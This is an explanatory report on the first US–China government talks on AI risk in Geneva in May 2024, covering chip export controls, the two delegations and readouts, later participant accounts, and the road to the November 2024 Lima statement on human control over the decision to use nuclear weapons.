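# The May 2024 US–China talks on AI risk in Geneva

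## Why the two governments agreed to talk, and on what terms

The Geneva talks of 14 May 2024 were the first meeting between the US and Chinese governments devoted to the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). They took place behind closed doors and ended without a joint statement. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024), the American officials came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department, and the Chinese officials came from six ministries, agencies and party offices.

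By then the two governments had been in open dispute over computer chips for more than a year and a half. Companies train the most capable AI systems on large numbers of specialized chips, and American firms such as Nvidia and AMD design the leading ones. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department imposed export controls restricting sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. The announcement by the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), cited the chips' military uses. Six days later, department officials described a wider aim at a briefing recorded in the law firm Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022). The United States would try to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies, as Jake Sullivan, President Joe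 Biden's national security adviser, had put it that September.

The department tightened the rules on 17 October 2023, this time with AI itself as a stated target. The law firm Baker McKenzie summarized the purpose as countering China's development of "advanced or frontier AI capabilities" that could improve weapons of mass destruction and conventional arms. "Frontier" systems are the most capable of their day. Biden met President Xi Jinping four weeks after the rules were tightened.

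US officials also used the word "advanced" about the Geneva talks, without defining it precisely. They declined to tell reporters which specific risks they would raise (The Washington Times, 2024). Keaten (2024), in *China and U.S. envoys to hold 1st top-level dialogue on artificial intelligence*, reported that the delegation would explain the voluntary commitments the White House had obtained from leading AI companies and its requirements for safety tests. These measures apply to developers of large general-purpose models, which gives some idea of what the officials had in mind. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that the American side came for a detailed technical conversation about the most extreme risks AI could cause.

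Chinese and American specialists had been discussing AI for years before their governments did, in Track 2 dialogues, which are meetings of experts who do not represent their governments. Brookings' *From Geneva AI security and US-China dialogue* (2026) is an interview with one participant, R. David Edelman, who by 2026 had spent seven years in one such dialogue on AI and national security. These meetings can reveal dangers and let each side hear how the other reasons. But their participants cannot change export rules or make military commitments, so the two countries needed official talks between governments to do either.

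### The agreement at Woodside

Biden and Xi met on 15 November 2023 at an estate in Woodside, near San Francisco, their first contact in a year. Before the meeting, in the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials Previewing the President's Upcoming Bilateral* (2023), an official warned reporters not to expect "a long list of outcomes or deliverables". Asked whether fentanyl, AI and Americans detained in China would come up, another official said only that it was possible.

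Two of those three subjects produced agreements. In the White House's *Remarks by President Biden in a Press Conference* (2023), Biden announced that the two countries would restart cooperation against the trade in chemicals used to make fentanyl, a synthetic opioid. They would also resume direct contact between their armed forces because, he said, misunderstandings are "how accidents happen". Their experts would also meet to "discuss risk and safety issues associated with artificial intelligence".

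The AI agreement had the least substance of the three. On drugs, the governments were reviving earlier cooperation, and they set up a working group. On military contact, they said they would reopen two established series of defense meetings, as well as telephone calls between theater commanders. Isaac Kardon pointed out in Huang, Kardon and Sheehan (2023), *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting*, that none of these channels was new; Beijing had long cut off defense contacts to show displeasure and then offered to restore them as a concession. For AI there was no earlier channel to restore, and the presidents announced neither an agenda nor a date. In the same commentary, Matt Sheehan called the result "a modest deliverable".

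Each government then published a readout, a summary of the closed meeting, and the two differ on the purpose of the AI talks. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) covers AI in one sentence, in which the leaders agree that talks between the two governments should address "the risks of advanced AI systems" and make AI safer. In China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), Xi mentions AI beside climate change as an emerging area of common interest, and the presidents agree to strengthen "dialogue and cooperation" in various areas, including government talks on AI. The ministry's text does not connect AI with risk or safety. It also reports that Biden was ready to strengthen cooperation with China on AI, which the American text does not mention and which fits poorly with the terms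 US officials set six months later.

The presidents had already disagreed about chips. According to the Chinese ministry, Xi told Biden that US export controls, investment screening and sanctions "seriously hurt China's legitimate interests", and asked him to lift the sanctions. The White House readout omits this complaint and gives Biden's position that the United States would keep its advanced technologies from being used against its own security, "without unduly limiting trade and investment".

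Setting a date took two more meetings. Sullivan and Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, met for twelve hours in Bangkok on 26 and 27 January 2024 and agreed to hold the talks in the spring. They also discussed chips. In the White House's *Background Press Call on APNSA Jake Sullivan's Meeting with Foreign Minister* (2024), an official repeated that the controls covered only a narrow band of the most advanced technologies with military uses, "a small yard, high fence". Wang replied that governments should not "overstretch" the idea of security or use it to hold back other countries' development, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi Holds Meetings with U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2024). On 26 April, in Beijing, Wang and the US Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, announced that the first AI talks would take place within weeks. The other two Woodside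 agreements were further along. According to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024), the two countries' top generals had spoken in December, defense officials had met in January, and talks on fentanyl were under way.

### The American terms

On Friday 10 May, US officials who insisted on anonymity briefed reporters by telephone, spending much of the call on the limits of the talks. Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss 'AI Risk'* has the fullest account. The officials said the meeting would be "an exchange of views on the technical risks of AI", with an emphasis on advanced systems. They expected no "deliverables", the diplomatic term for results a government can announce, and did not intend to draft a joint statement. They ruled out technical collaboration and any joint work on frontier research. They also said that "our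 technology protection policies are not up for negotiation", a phrase broad enough to cover both the chip controls and Biden's order of August 2023 restricting American investment in China's AI industry.

Reporters asked what remained on the agenda. When asked whether the two sides would discuss keeping AI out of the command of nuclear weapons, an official expected "a discussion of the full range of risks" but would not prejudge specifics. The official said election interference was "not specifically on the agenda". On Chinese theft of AI technology, the official said that the White House did not involve itself in law enforcement, but that each side would air its concerns. Capelouto (2024), in *US and China's AI talks likely won't result in any deals*, inferred from these answers that nuclear arsenals were probably off the agenda. That inference goes too far, since the official had refused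 to commit either way. The State Department did want the subject settled. Earlier that month Paul Dean, one of its arms control officials, had said that the United States would never leave a decision on nuclear use to AI and would welcome the same statement from China and Russia. Xi joined Biden in making a similar statement in Lima that November.

American politics partly explains the low expectations set for the talks. Yukon Huang, in the Carnegie commentary on Woodside, observed that Biden could not politically risk looking conciliatory when both parties in Washington were hostile to China. US officials were also addressing allies. They said that they had consulted them at length and that the allies understood the "limited nature" of the talks, which were "fundamentally different" from American work with like-minded partners.

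There was also a reasonable case for modest goals. In the same commentary, Sheehan had advised Washington to put mutual awareness and the exchange of good practice ahead of binding agreements. He argued that domestic rules, such as Biden's executive order on AI and China's own regulations and technical standards, were the real constraint on the people building AI models, so a treaty would matter less than each government's understanding of the other's rules. The American terms of May 2024 are close to this advice, and by Sheehan's reasoning a meeting could be worth holding even without a joint statement.

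### What each side hoped to gain

The Americans wanted information first. "We're focused on how both sides define risk and safety here," an official told reporters, according to Dou (2024) in the Washington Post. Outside technology experts in the US similarly hoped the meeting might offer a glimpse into Beijing's thinking, according to the Associated Press' *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva* (2024).

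The Americans also wanted to complain in person. An official said on the call that China was deploying AI across civilian, military and national security fields, in many cases in ways that undermined the security of the United States and its allies. NY1's *U.S., China to hold meeting on artificial intelligence as officials express concerns* (2024) adds that the delegation meant to convey the allies' worries as well, in a "unified message". The label "technical risks" does not quite cover this aim. The American agenda included both dangers that the two governments might study together, such as a model that behaves unpredictably, and grievances against China, such as its army's use of models that work perfectly well.

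Another motive for the United States was to improve its standing with other countries, and simply holding the talks helped with that. Washington and Beijing were competing to write the international rules for AI, and an official quoted by Han (2024), in *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on 'risks'*, said that American credibility with much of the world would grow "if we're seen as engaging seriously" with China on safety.

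Beijing said much less in advance. Wang Wenbin listed the topics as the risks of AI, its global governance and "other issues of respective concern" in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin's Regular Press Conference on May 14, 2024* (2024). Liu Pengyu, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, told Dou that the dialogue would also affect other nations and that the two sides had a responsibility to be candid. China had already been promoting global governance of AI. Xi had announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and China wanted the United Nations to take the leading role in governing AI. The Star Tribune's *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China* remarked that this could sideline the United States.

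Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, told Han that China believed it could gain insight and influence from international discussions even if the Americans refused to cooperate on developing AI. It also wanted to be seen as "a responsible power" ready to lead in international governance. So both governments hoped that others were watching the talks. The Institute for China-America Studies, also in Washington, saw a wider gap between their priorities. It thought the United States cared about managing frontier models, especially high-risk ones, while China would have preferred to discuss developing AI together, which the American terms had ruled out.

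There is good evidence that export controls were among China's aims, although no Chinese statement before the meeting lists them as one. Xi had raised them at Woodside, and Wang had made the same argument in more general terms in Bangkok. Two years after the talks, Singer, who convenes Track 2 dialogues between American and Chinese AI experts, wrote that the Chinese participants in Geneva "were motivated to lift export controls" and that the two sides had expected different conversations. A bargain that he calls "chips for safety" might have combined the two agendas, with the United States easing its controls on AI chips and China committing to stronger safety measures. Singer says the idea was rejected in 2024, and he thinks that was the right decision.

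US officials could answer that Beijing had other places to discuss chips, which would leave Geneva free for safety. At Bangkok, both sides had welcomed continuing talks on technology restrictions between the US Treasury and Commerce secretaries and their Chinese counterparts. But the separation was hard to defend to Chinese officials, because the October 2023 controls openly targeted China's progress in frontier AI, which the Americans also proposed to discuss in Geneva. Washington saw the controls as reducing a risk, while Xi had described them at Woodside as an attempt to stifle China's technological progress.

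The terms did not stop the Chinese delegation from raising the US chip rules, and Wang Wenbin's phrase "other issues of respective concern" left ample room to do so. But the terms meant that the American side would have nothing to offer on those rules, even though its delegation would include officials from the Commerce Department, which writes them.

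## What happened in the room on 14 May 2024

About nine officials from each side talked for seven hours at a hotel in Geneva, according to Bloomberg's *Seven hours in Geneva hotel highlights US-China struggle on AI*, which The Japan Times also carried. The report mentions one mishap, a broken coffee machine. The rest of the public record consists of two short readouts, some press reporting and later comments from a few of those involved.

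### The delegations

Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center led the American side. Chhabra was senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council (NSC), the president's foreign policy staff. Center was the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. Officials from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department accompanied them.

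Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs, led the Chinese delegation. It included officials from the Ministry of Science and Technology, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the Cyberspace Administration (which regulates the internet), the National Development and Reform Commission (the state planning agency) and the office of the Communist Party's Central Foreign Affairs Commission.

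The two governments agree on this list. Both governments' readouts name every Chinese body on it, and neither government listed a defense ministry. Yang's department posted the Chinese readout on WeChat, and the newsletter Geopolitechs translated it in full.

Manoj Harjani called the participants "mid-level" in *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. That is more accurate than the "top" or "high-level" used in press reports, because the three officials who chaired the meeting ranked below ministers and could explain their governments' policies more easily than change them.

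### The two readouts

Both governments published their accounts the next day. Each is a few paragraphs long, and they cover similar ground in different terms.

| | US readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | "Candid and constructive" | "In-depth, professional, and constructive" |
| Subject | AI risk and safety | AI risks, global governance, other issues of mutual concern |
| Benefits of AI | Sustainable development in rich and poor countries | Economic and social development |
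| Aims for AI systems | "Safe, secure, and trustworthy" | "Beneficial, safe, and fair" |
| International rules | A global consensus | A global framework and standards, with the United Nations in the lead |
| Complaint | "Misuse of AI, including by the PRC" | US "restrictions and pressure" |
| Next step | Keep lines of communication open | Carry out what Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside |

Only the Chinese ministry reported a shared conclusion, a modest one that AI brings opportunities and risks. Both countries had already signed a statement on the need to address AI's risks at a summit in Britain the previous November, as Han noted.

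The clearest policy difference was over international rules. The White House wrote of consensus and mentioned neither the United Nations nor binding standards. Reuters reported in *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks* that, before the talks, a US official had told reporters Washington wanted to find out whether some rules could be "embraced by all countries". Su Xiaohui, a Chinese foreign policy scholar, gave Beijing's reasoning in *China and US take measures to raise awareness on AI governance* (Zhang, 2024). She said a UN role would keep some countries from using AI to suppress and encircle others.

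This position also appeals to developing countries that have no leading AI companies. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) describes American officials as competing for the same countries' approval by stressing what AI could do for development. That probably explains why a readout about risk and safety includes a sentence on sustainable development.

### Misuse and restrictions

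The American complaint is one sentence long. The word "including" implies that China was not alone in misusing AI, but Adrienne Watson, the NSC spokesperson who issued the statement, did not name the others or specify the kind of misuse, as *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) pointed out. For context, Keaten and Chan described China's surveillance system, which uses street cameras and tracks people through their phones, and some American lawmakers' fear that China could back the use of AI-generated fakes for political disinformation. They added that China, unlike the United States, had passed laws against manipulative fakes.

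A commentary in Geopolitechs guessed at surveillance, disinformation and human rights, and suggested that the White House had domestic voters in mind. Both are outsiders' interpretations. Before the meeting, the officials had also complained about the Chinese armed forces' growing focus on AI, according to Radio Free Asia.

English translations of China's complaint differ, and "restrictions and pressure" is the mildest. CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), which appeared on the Chinese government's English website, has "restrictions and repression", and Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) has "restrictions and suppression". The Chinese word, *daya*, is closest to "suppression". The ministry did not specify the restrictions either, but there is little doubt about what it meant. Harjani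 took the phrase to refer "clearly" to export controls, and Keaten and Chan also mentioned Biden's limits on investment in Chinese AI.

Beijing also had a new grievance. Reuters had reported earlier that month that the Biden administration was considering restricting exports of the most advanced AI models, in addition to the chips that run them. Lü Xiang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences told Global Times, a state newspaper, that such moves showed American hardliners were not going to change. Li Haidong, a professor at the China Foreign Affairs University, defended the protest as responsible. He argued that China wanted stable relations so that everyone could benefit from AI, and therefore had to point out what the United States was doing wrong.

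### Military use

It is harder to establish how far the delegations discussed military AI. Before the meeting, US officials had left open whether the talks would cover nuclear weapons. One told Radio Free Asia that the talks continued Cold War efforts with the Soviet Union to prevent a nuclear war. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment told Han that he did not expect the talks to go deeply into military uses. He said that Chinese policy experts favored keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons, but that the topic was "politically unappealing" to the leadership.

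Bloomberg reported after the meeting that officials from both sides had stressed a shared wish to prevent disasters such as a nuclear war triggered by a computer. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, writes that the Lima statement of November 2024 took more than a year to negotiate, so the governments were already discussing nuclear decisions when the delegations met in May, which makes Bloomberg's report credible. The unfinished negotiation could also explain why neither government's readout mentions military AI.

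Military AI was most likely one subject among several at the meeting, and the danger of accidental nuclear war was probably an easy part of it to agree on. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the meeting "focused on AI military applications", but most of the evidence is against this. Neither side listed any defense officials. Military AI is not among the topics that Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) announced the day before. A month after the talks, China-US Focus mentioned defense departments only as possible participants in later rounds. People who were in the room have since described an argument about runaway AI and export controls.

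### What participants said later

The fullest description of the session is in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). Four attendees told the newspaper that the Americans arrived with high hopes and soon lost them. The Chinese officials treated runaway AI, meaning systems that escape human control, as an academic concern and quickly turned to export controls.

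The newspaper did not name the four or give their nationality, though the story follows the American point of view. They remembered high hopes, but US officials had told reporters on a press call on 10 May to expect no results. Perhaps the delegation had hoped for a serious discussion of the dangers, which would not have required an agreement. An earlier report supports the story on export controls, at least. China-US Focus reported in June 2024 that the Chinese side had sought to reverse American limits on technology and had proposed joint research projects instead. Before the meeting, Washington had ruled out joint research on frontier AI.

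Two former American officials explain the Chinese reaction differently. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese were not as "AGI-pilled" as the Americans. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, and many in the American industry expect it to transform the world. Sullivan said Chinese officials were thinking about AI in factories and services, so talk of losing control struck them as "a bit abstract". He added that Beijing tends to see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

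Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that the Chinese are as uninterested in AGI, or as ignorant of its risks, as they claim. He told the newspaper that Chinese technologists watch American AI closely and that China is not behind by choice. Better evidence of the danger could change minds in Beijing if Sullivan is right, but if Remler is right, the skepticism in Geneva was partly a bargaining position that evidence alone would not have shifted. However, Remler relies largely on what the heads of Chinese AI labs were saying in 2026 about their shortage of computing power, which is weak evidence of what officials believed in 2024.

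The Chinese side's account comes from scholars and commentators outside the delegation. In *Keeping the genie bottled*, Sun and Zhang (2024) of Tsinghua University write that China is mainly interested in AI as a source of economic and social progress. They list information warfare, data leaks and the spread of false or harmful information as dangers for China, but not loss of control. The first obstacle to cooperation they name is American export controls. So the priorities that disappointed the Americans were common in Beijing's policy circles, and the Chinese officials may not have been changing the subject on purpose.

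The Geopolitechs commentator, who had joined several expert discussions in the months before, describes the same gap. American experts wanted to know whether China took catastrophic risks seriously. Most Chinese experts worried about China's right to develop AI and about how far the export controls would reach. Some of them thought China was already ahead on regulation, since its companies had to watermark AI output, use lawful training data and pass safety evaluations. The United States relied on voluntary commitments from companies and on an executive order that the next president might cancel. According to Keaten, the US delegation planned to present such commitments in Geneva, and they would not have impressed listeners with these views. The commentator also thought that concrete research was still needed to show that the extreme risks existed.

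### Experts and diplomats

American analysts often blame the disappointing result on a mismatch between the two delegations. Singer writes that the United States brought technical experts while China brought foreign policy experts. MacCarthy and Schonander make the same argument and conclude that this is why the talks turned to politics and trade.

The delegation lists don't fit this explanation well. Four of the six Chinese bodies deal with science, industry, economic planning or the internet, and only two with foreign policy. Both American leaders held national security or diplomatic posts. The Commerce Department houses both the government's technical standards institute and the bureau that writes the export controls. But the lists show only the agencies, not the officials they sent. The six Chinese bodies sent about nine people, or one or two each, and a science ministry can send someone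 whose job is foreign relations. Singer, who knows many Chinese AI experts through his Track 2 work, may be right about the individuals.

China's choice of leader supports a milder version of his argument. Geopolitechs pointed out that China had put its North America department in charge, although the ministry's arms control department handles international negotiations on AI. It inferred that Beijing saw the dialogue mainly as part of its relations with the United States, much like talks on climate change, and that AI safety came second. Officials who work on that relationship would be likely to raise the two countries' main dispute over AI.

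Ryan Hass, who conducts the interview in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), blames poor preparation. He calls the 2024 talks "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared", and says each side came with its own expectations about the agenda and the results. The governments had discussed the agenda several times beforehand, according to Han, and Xinhua described the topics as agreed. But the list of topics ended with "other issues of respective concern", which let each side raise whatever it liked, so the two governments could accept the wording and still expect different meetings.

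Hass proposes that diplomats settle the agenda in advance, and MacCarthy and Schonander propose sending technical experts along with senior officials. Either step might have improved the discussion of risk, but the Chinese side would still have raised the chip controls in 2024. Xi had complained to Biden about them in person, and any Chinese delegation, whatever its expertise, would probably have had instructions to do the same.

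### Chips for safety

Washington could also have tried a "chips for safety" exchange, trading looser controls for Chinese safety commitments. Singer approves of the idea's rejection in 2024 but does not say who proposed it or whether anyone raised it in Geneva. The American delegation had no mandate to discuss it there.

He wants Washington to refuse again and proposes a narrow dialogue on how to test models for extreme risks. He doesn't argue in detail against the exchange itself, but his proposal suggests an objection. People could misuse an American or a Chinese model to cause a catastrophe in either country, so both governments have their own reasons to prevent it, and neither should need a concession to do so. MacCarthy and Schonander likewise want each country to adopt safety measures without waiting for a concession from the other, and would leave export controls out of the safety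 talks.

Other specialists disagree about how chip export controls affect the chances of cooperation, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls under Biden, thinks China sees American interest in talks as a chance to win concessions and catch up. He would tighten the controls during talks, because a longer lead would give the United States more freedom to choose its own AI rules and then press China to adopt them. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations, who calls the controls "an act of aggression", would consider relaxing them in exchange for cooperation. He argues that the United States has room to compromise because the controls have not stopped China from building powerful AI.

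Verification is a problem for Mallaby's side. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) describes chips as the most "readily verifiable" test of sincerity in the AI dialogue. Safety promises are much harder to check because, as Sullivan observes, inspectors cannot count algorithms the way they count missiles. The United States would be giving up something tangible for commitments it could not easily confirm.

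Singer's reasoning is stronger for 2026 than for 2024. It depends on Chinese officials seeing extreme risks as real, and attendees say the officials in Geneva did not. Singer says this has changed and cites the Shanghai AI Lab, which has since developed its own tests for such risks.

### Whether the meeting was worth holding

Singer writes that the Geneva talks "failed to deliver meaningful progress". Sullivan concedes that they produced no significant results but considers it "an important step" that they happened at all. He also writes that the two sides identified critical areas of risk that needed further work. He does not list these areas, and neither readout mentions them, so outsiders cannot judge how much the delegations agreed on. Sullivan is also defending his own policy, since he and Wang Yi had arranged the talks.

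Observers with no part in that policy also viewed the meeting fairly positively. Harjani valued it as a precedent for later talks. The Geopolitechs commentator called it a "dialogue for the sake of dialogue" but considered a calm discussion a success in itself when relations were so tense. In 2026, the Fudan scholars described it as the formal start of a channel between the governments. In June 2024, Nathaniel Fick, the US ambassador for cyberspace and digital policy, said that Washington was interested in continuing the talks and that the two governments could compare how they were aligning frontier AI with human values.

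Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Xi and Wang had seemed in private to accept the need for some cooperation. But they felt much less urgency than the Americans and expected the process to take years. On that timetable, a first meeting could be useful even without results, as long as a second one followed.

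## From Geneva to the Lima statement on nuclear weapons

When the delegations met in Geneva, the United States had publicly promised to keep people in control of its nuclear weapons, and China had not. In July 2022, France, Britain and the United States submitted *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022) to a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, promising to maintain "human control and involvement" in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. The U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) contains a similar pledge to keep a human "in the loop". Both texts cover more than the president's own decision. "Informing" includes the warnings and advice that reach him, and "executing" includes what happens to his order afterwards.

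On 2 May 2024, State Department official Paul Dean asked China and Russia to match the pledge, as France and Britain already had. He suggested that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council could make it together, according to The Edge Malaysia. Paul Scharre, a specialist in military AI at a Washington think tank, told the Associated Press on the day of the Geneva talks that China's military had made no such commitment.

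Beijing wanted a different promise, that nuclear powers would not use the weapons first against each other. On 16 October 1964, the day of its first nuclear test, China declared that it would never be the first to use nuclear weapons. In 1994 it sent the other four recognized nuclear powers a draft no-first-use treaty. It returned to the idea with an appeal in February 2024, and in July its Ministry of Foreign Affairs published draft terms in *No-first-use of Nuclear Weapons Initiative* (2024). Each party would renounce first use against the others "at any time and under any circumstances", but could withdraw if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. The draft terms do not provide for inspections.

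The United States had already rejected a no-first-use policy. The Defense Department considered one for its 2022 review and found the risk unacceptable, because rivals could do enormous damage to the United States and its allies with non-nuclear weapons. *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals* (Liang and Kuramitsu, 2024) reports that Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary of state for arms control, also questioned in May 2024 how China's policy fitted with its nuclear buildup. The Defense Department expected China to increase its operational warheads from 500 to 1,000 by 2030.

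China could accept the American principle of human control without weakening its own promise of no first use, because the two do not conflict. No first use limits when a country may fire nuclear weapons, and human control limits who or what may decide to fire them. No first use would still allow a machine to retaliate automatically after a nuclear attack, and human control would still allow a president to strike first.

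### From May to September 2024

The United States and China agreed most easily on civilian AI, at the United Nations. The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI on 21 March 2024, before the Geneva talks. The United States led the drafting, and China was among 123 co-sponsors. On 1 July the Assembly adopted a Chinese-led resolution on helping poorer countries develop AI, which the United States co-sponsored, according to Bloomberg (2024). Both resolutions passed by consensus and are non-binding.

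Fu Cong, China's UN ambassador, thanked the Americans for their part in the July resolution and in the same appearance attacked a proposed US rule on investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. Lederer (2024) reported in *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution* that Fu also said China broadly supported a plan by some countries for a resolution on military AI. So Beijing did not object to discussing military AI, at least at the UN.

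Talks on nuclear weapons themselves went badly. In November 2023, shortly before the Woodside summit, American officials met their Chinese counterparts in Washington and proposed advance notice of missile launches, a crisis hotline and steps to avoid dangerous encounters in space. Jenkins told a Senate committee on 15 May 2024, the day after the Geneva talks, that China had given no substantive response and had declined another meeting.

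Two months later, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said that Beijing was holding off on further arms control consultations because continued US arms sales to Taiwan had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere" (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2024*, 2024). Liang (2024), in *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*, treats Lin's words as confirmation that China had rejected the American offer. But China had been declining a second meeting since at least mid-May, so Taiwan may be only part of the reason.

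The AI dialogue was going better. Sullivan met Wang Yi over two days in Beijing at the end of August. In its readout, the White House (2024) listed AI safety and risk among the subjects on which they had discussed next steps. *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that they agreed to hold a second round of AI talks "at an appropriate time". Neither government mentioned control of nuclear weapons, and Sullivan did not mention it at his closing press conference on 29 August (White House, 2024, transcript). He later said that the negotiation on that subject was well advanced by then.

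Twelve days later China passed up a chance to take a public position at a summit on responsible military AI, which officials from 96 countries attended in Seoul on 9 and 10 September. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit* reports that 61 countries endorsed the summit's "Blueprint for Action" and 30, including China, did not. The blueprint is not binding but, according to Fortune (2024), it includes a clause on the need to maintain "human control and involvement for all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons.

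China had endorsed a more modest "call to action" at the previous summit, in The Hague in 2023, according to DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use*. It may have refused to endorse the Seoul blueprint for reasons other than the nuclear clause, since the blueprint covered much else. But the clause repeats the formula that the three Western nuclear powers had used in 2022, and it is broader than the sentence Xi accepted two months after the Seoul summit.

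### Why one sentence took more than a year

If Sullivan is right about how long the negotiation took, it began at or before the Woodside summit. When reporters in Lima asked him whether China's position had changed, he replied, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside," and left them to infer the answer (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

He has since given two reasons for the delay. One is that Chinese officials are "inherently sceptical" of American proposals to reduce risk, which is consistent with China's failure to answer the three proposals of November 2023. The imbalance between the arsenals may help explain this scepticism. Estimates that RSIS cited after the Geneva talks put the American arsenal at 3,708 warheads and China's at about 500, and Washington was pressing China to be more open about its forces. A country with far fewer weapons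 has reason to suspect that such openness would mainly help the other side.

The other reason is Russia, which had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies. Accepting it from the Americans would open what Sullivan calls "daylight" between China and Russia. China valued its partnership with Russia, which Xi and Vladimir Putin agreed to deepen when they met in Beijing on 16 May, two days after the Geneva talks. Dean had suggested a statement by all five permanent members of the Security Council, which would have needed Russia's consent. Biden and Xi could agree on a sentence without that consent, but it still put China on record for something Russia opposed.

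MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the two governments bargained only over the timing and context of the announcement, and that each already meant to keep humans in charge for its own reasons. They are probably right about the policy, but the wording differs from the 2022 American pledge in ways that suggest the governments bargained over the text too. Sullivan had an interest in showing that the result was hard to get.

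### The words of the statement

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. It was their last meeting before Biden left office. According to the White House (2024) readout, they "affirmed" a need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed the need to weigh the risks of military AI in general and to develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner".

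Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), which appeared on the Chinese government's website, has almost the same sentence on nuclear weapons as the American version. In it, the leaders "stressed" the need for "human control, instead of AI," over the decision to use them. Read literally, the American sentence is a little broader because it would exclude any automatic launch system, including a simple mechanical trigger, while the Chinese one contrasts humans only with AI. Neither government has suggested that it intended a difference.

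Elsewhere in the American readout, the leaders affirm the need to address the risks of AI systems and improve their safety. Xinhua's short dispatch mentions international cooperation and "AI for good for all", but not risk or safety. China's readout of the Woodside summit also omitted both.

### From warning to launch

Nuclear command and control is the people, procedures and systems that detect an attack, decide on a response and transmit the order. The decision is one step in this process, as a hypothetical American case shows.

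Suppose satellites detect heat from what seem to be forty missiles. A program compares the readings with radar tracks and reports a probable attack on American missile silos. Officers assess the report and brief the president. Another program has ranked the prepared responses and estimates that the attack would destroy most of the missiles in the silos if the president waited. The president could have as little as ten minutes from the first warning until the missiles explode, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Failures of Biden's Nuclear Posture Review*. He can launch at once or, as the Council on Foreign Relations explains, "ride out" the attack and respond with the forces that survive. He decides to launch, and the military sends the order to the crews.

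| Step | What AI might do | Lima statement | US pledge of 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Find missile launches in sensor data | Open | Human involved, as part of "informing" |
| Assessment | Judge whether the attack is real | Open | Human involved, as part of "informing" |
| Options | Rank the possible responses | Open | Human involved, as part of "informing" |
| Decision | Choose whether to launch | Human control | Human involved |
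| Transmission | Route and check the order | Open | Human involved, as part of "executing" |

The president in this example has complied with the Lima statement. If the first program was wrong and there were no missiles, he has started a nuclear war by mistake. The US Department of Defense says its safeguards make this unlikely. It has several independent kinds of sensor, its forces can survive a first attack, and in the most plausible scenarios the president would have time for full deliberation. It keeps the ability to launch while under attack but says it does not rely on that ability. These are American policies, and the Lima statement does not require either country to have them.

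The statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so the common paraphrase, that Biden and Xi agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, is wrong. Headlines encouraged the misunderstanding. Dawn ran a Reuters report under the headline *Biden, Xi agree to ‘no AI control over nuclear weapons’*, which extends the statement from that decision to the weapons as a whole. The headline of Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2024), *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons*, is similarly broad, but the article's first sentence accurately refers to decisions over the use of the weapons. Even the stricter American pledge does not ban AI from the other steps, because a person in the loop can work alongside a machine.

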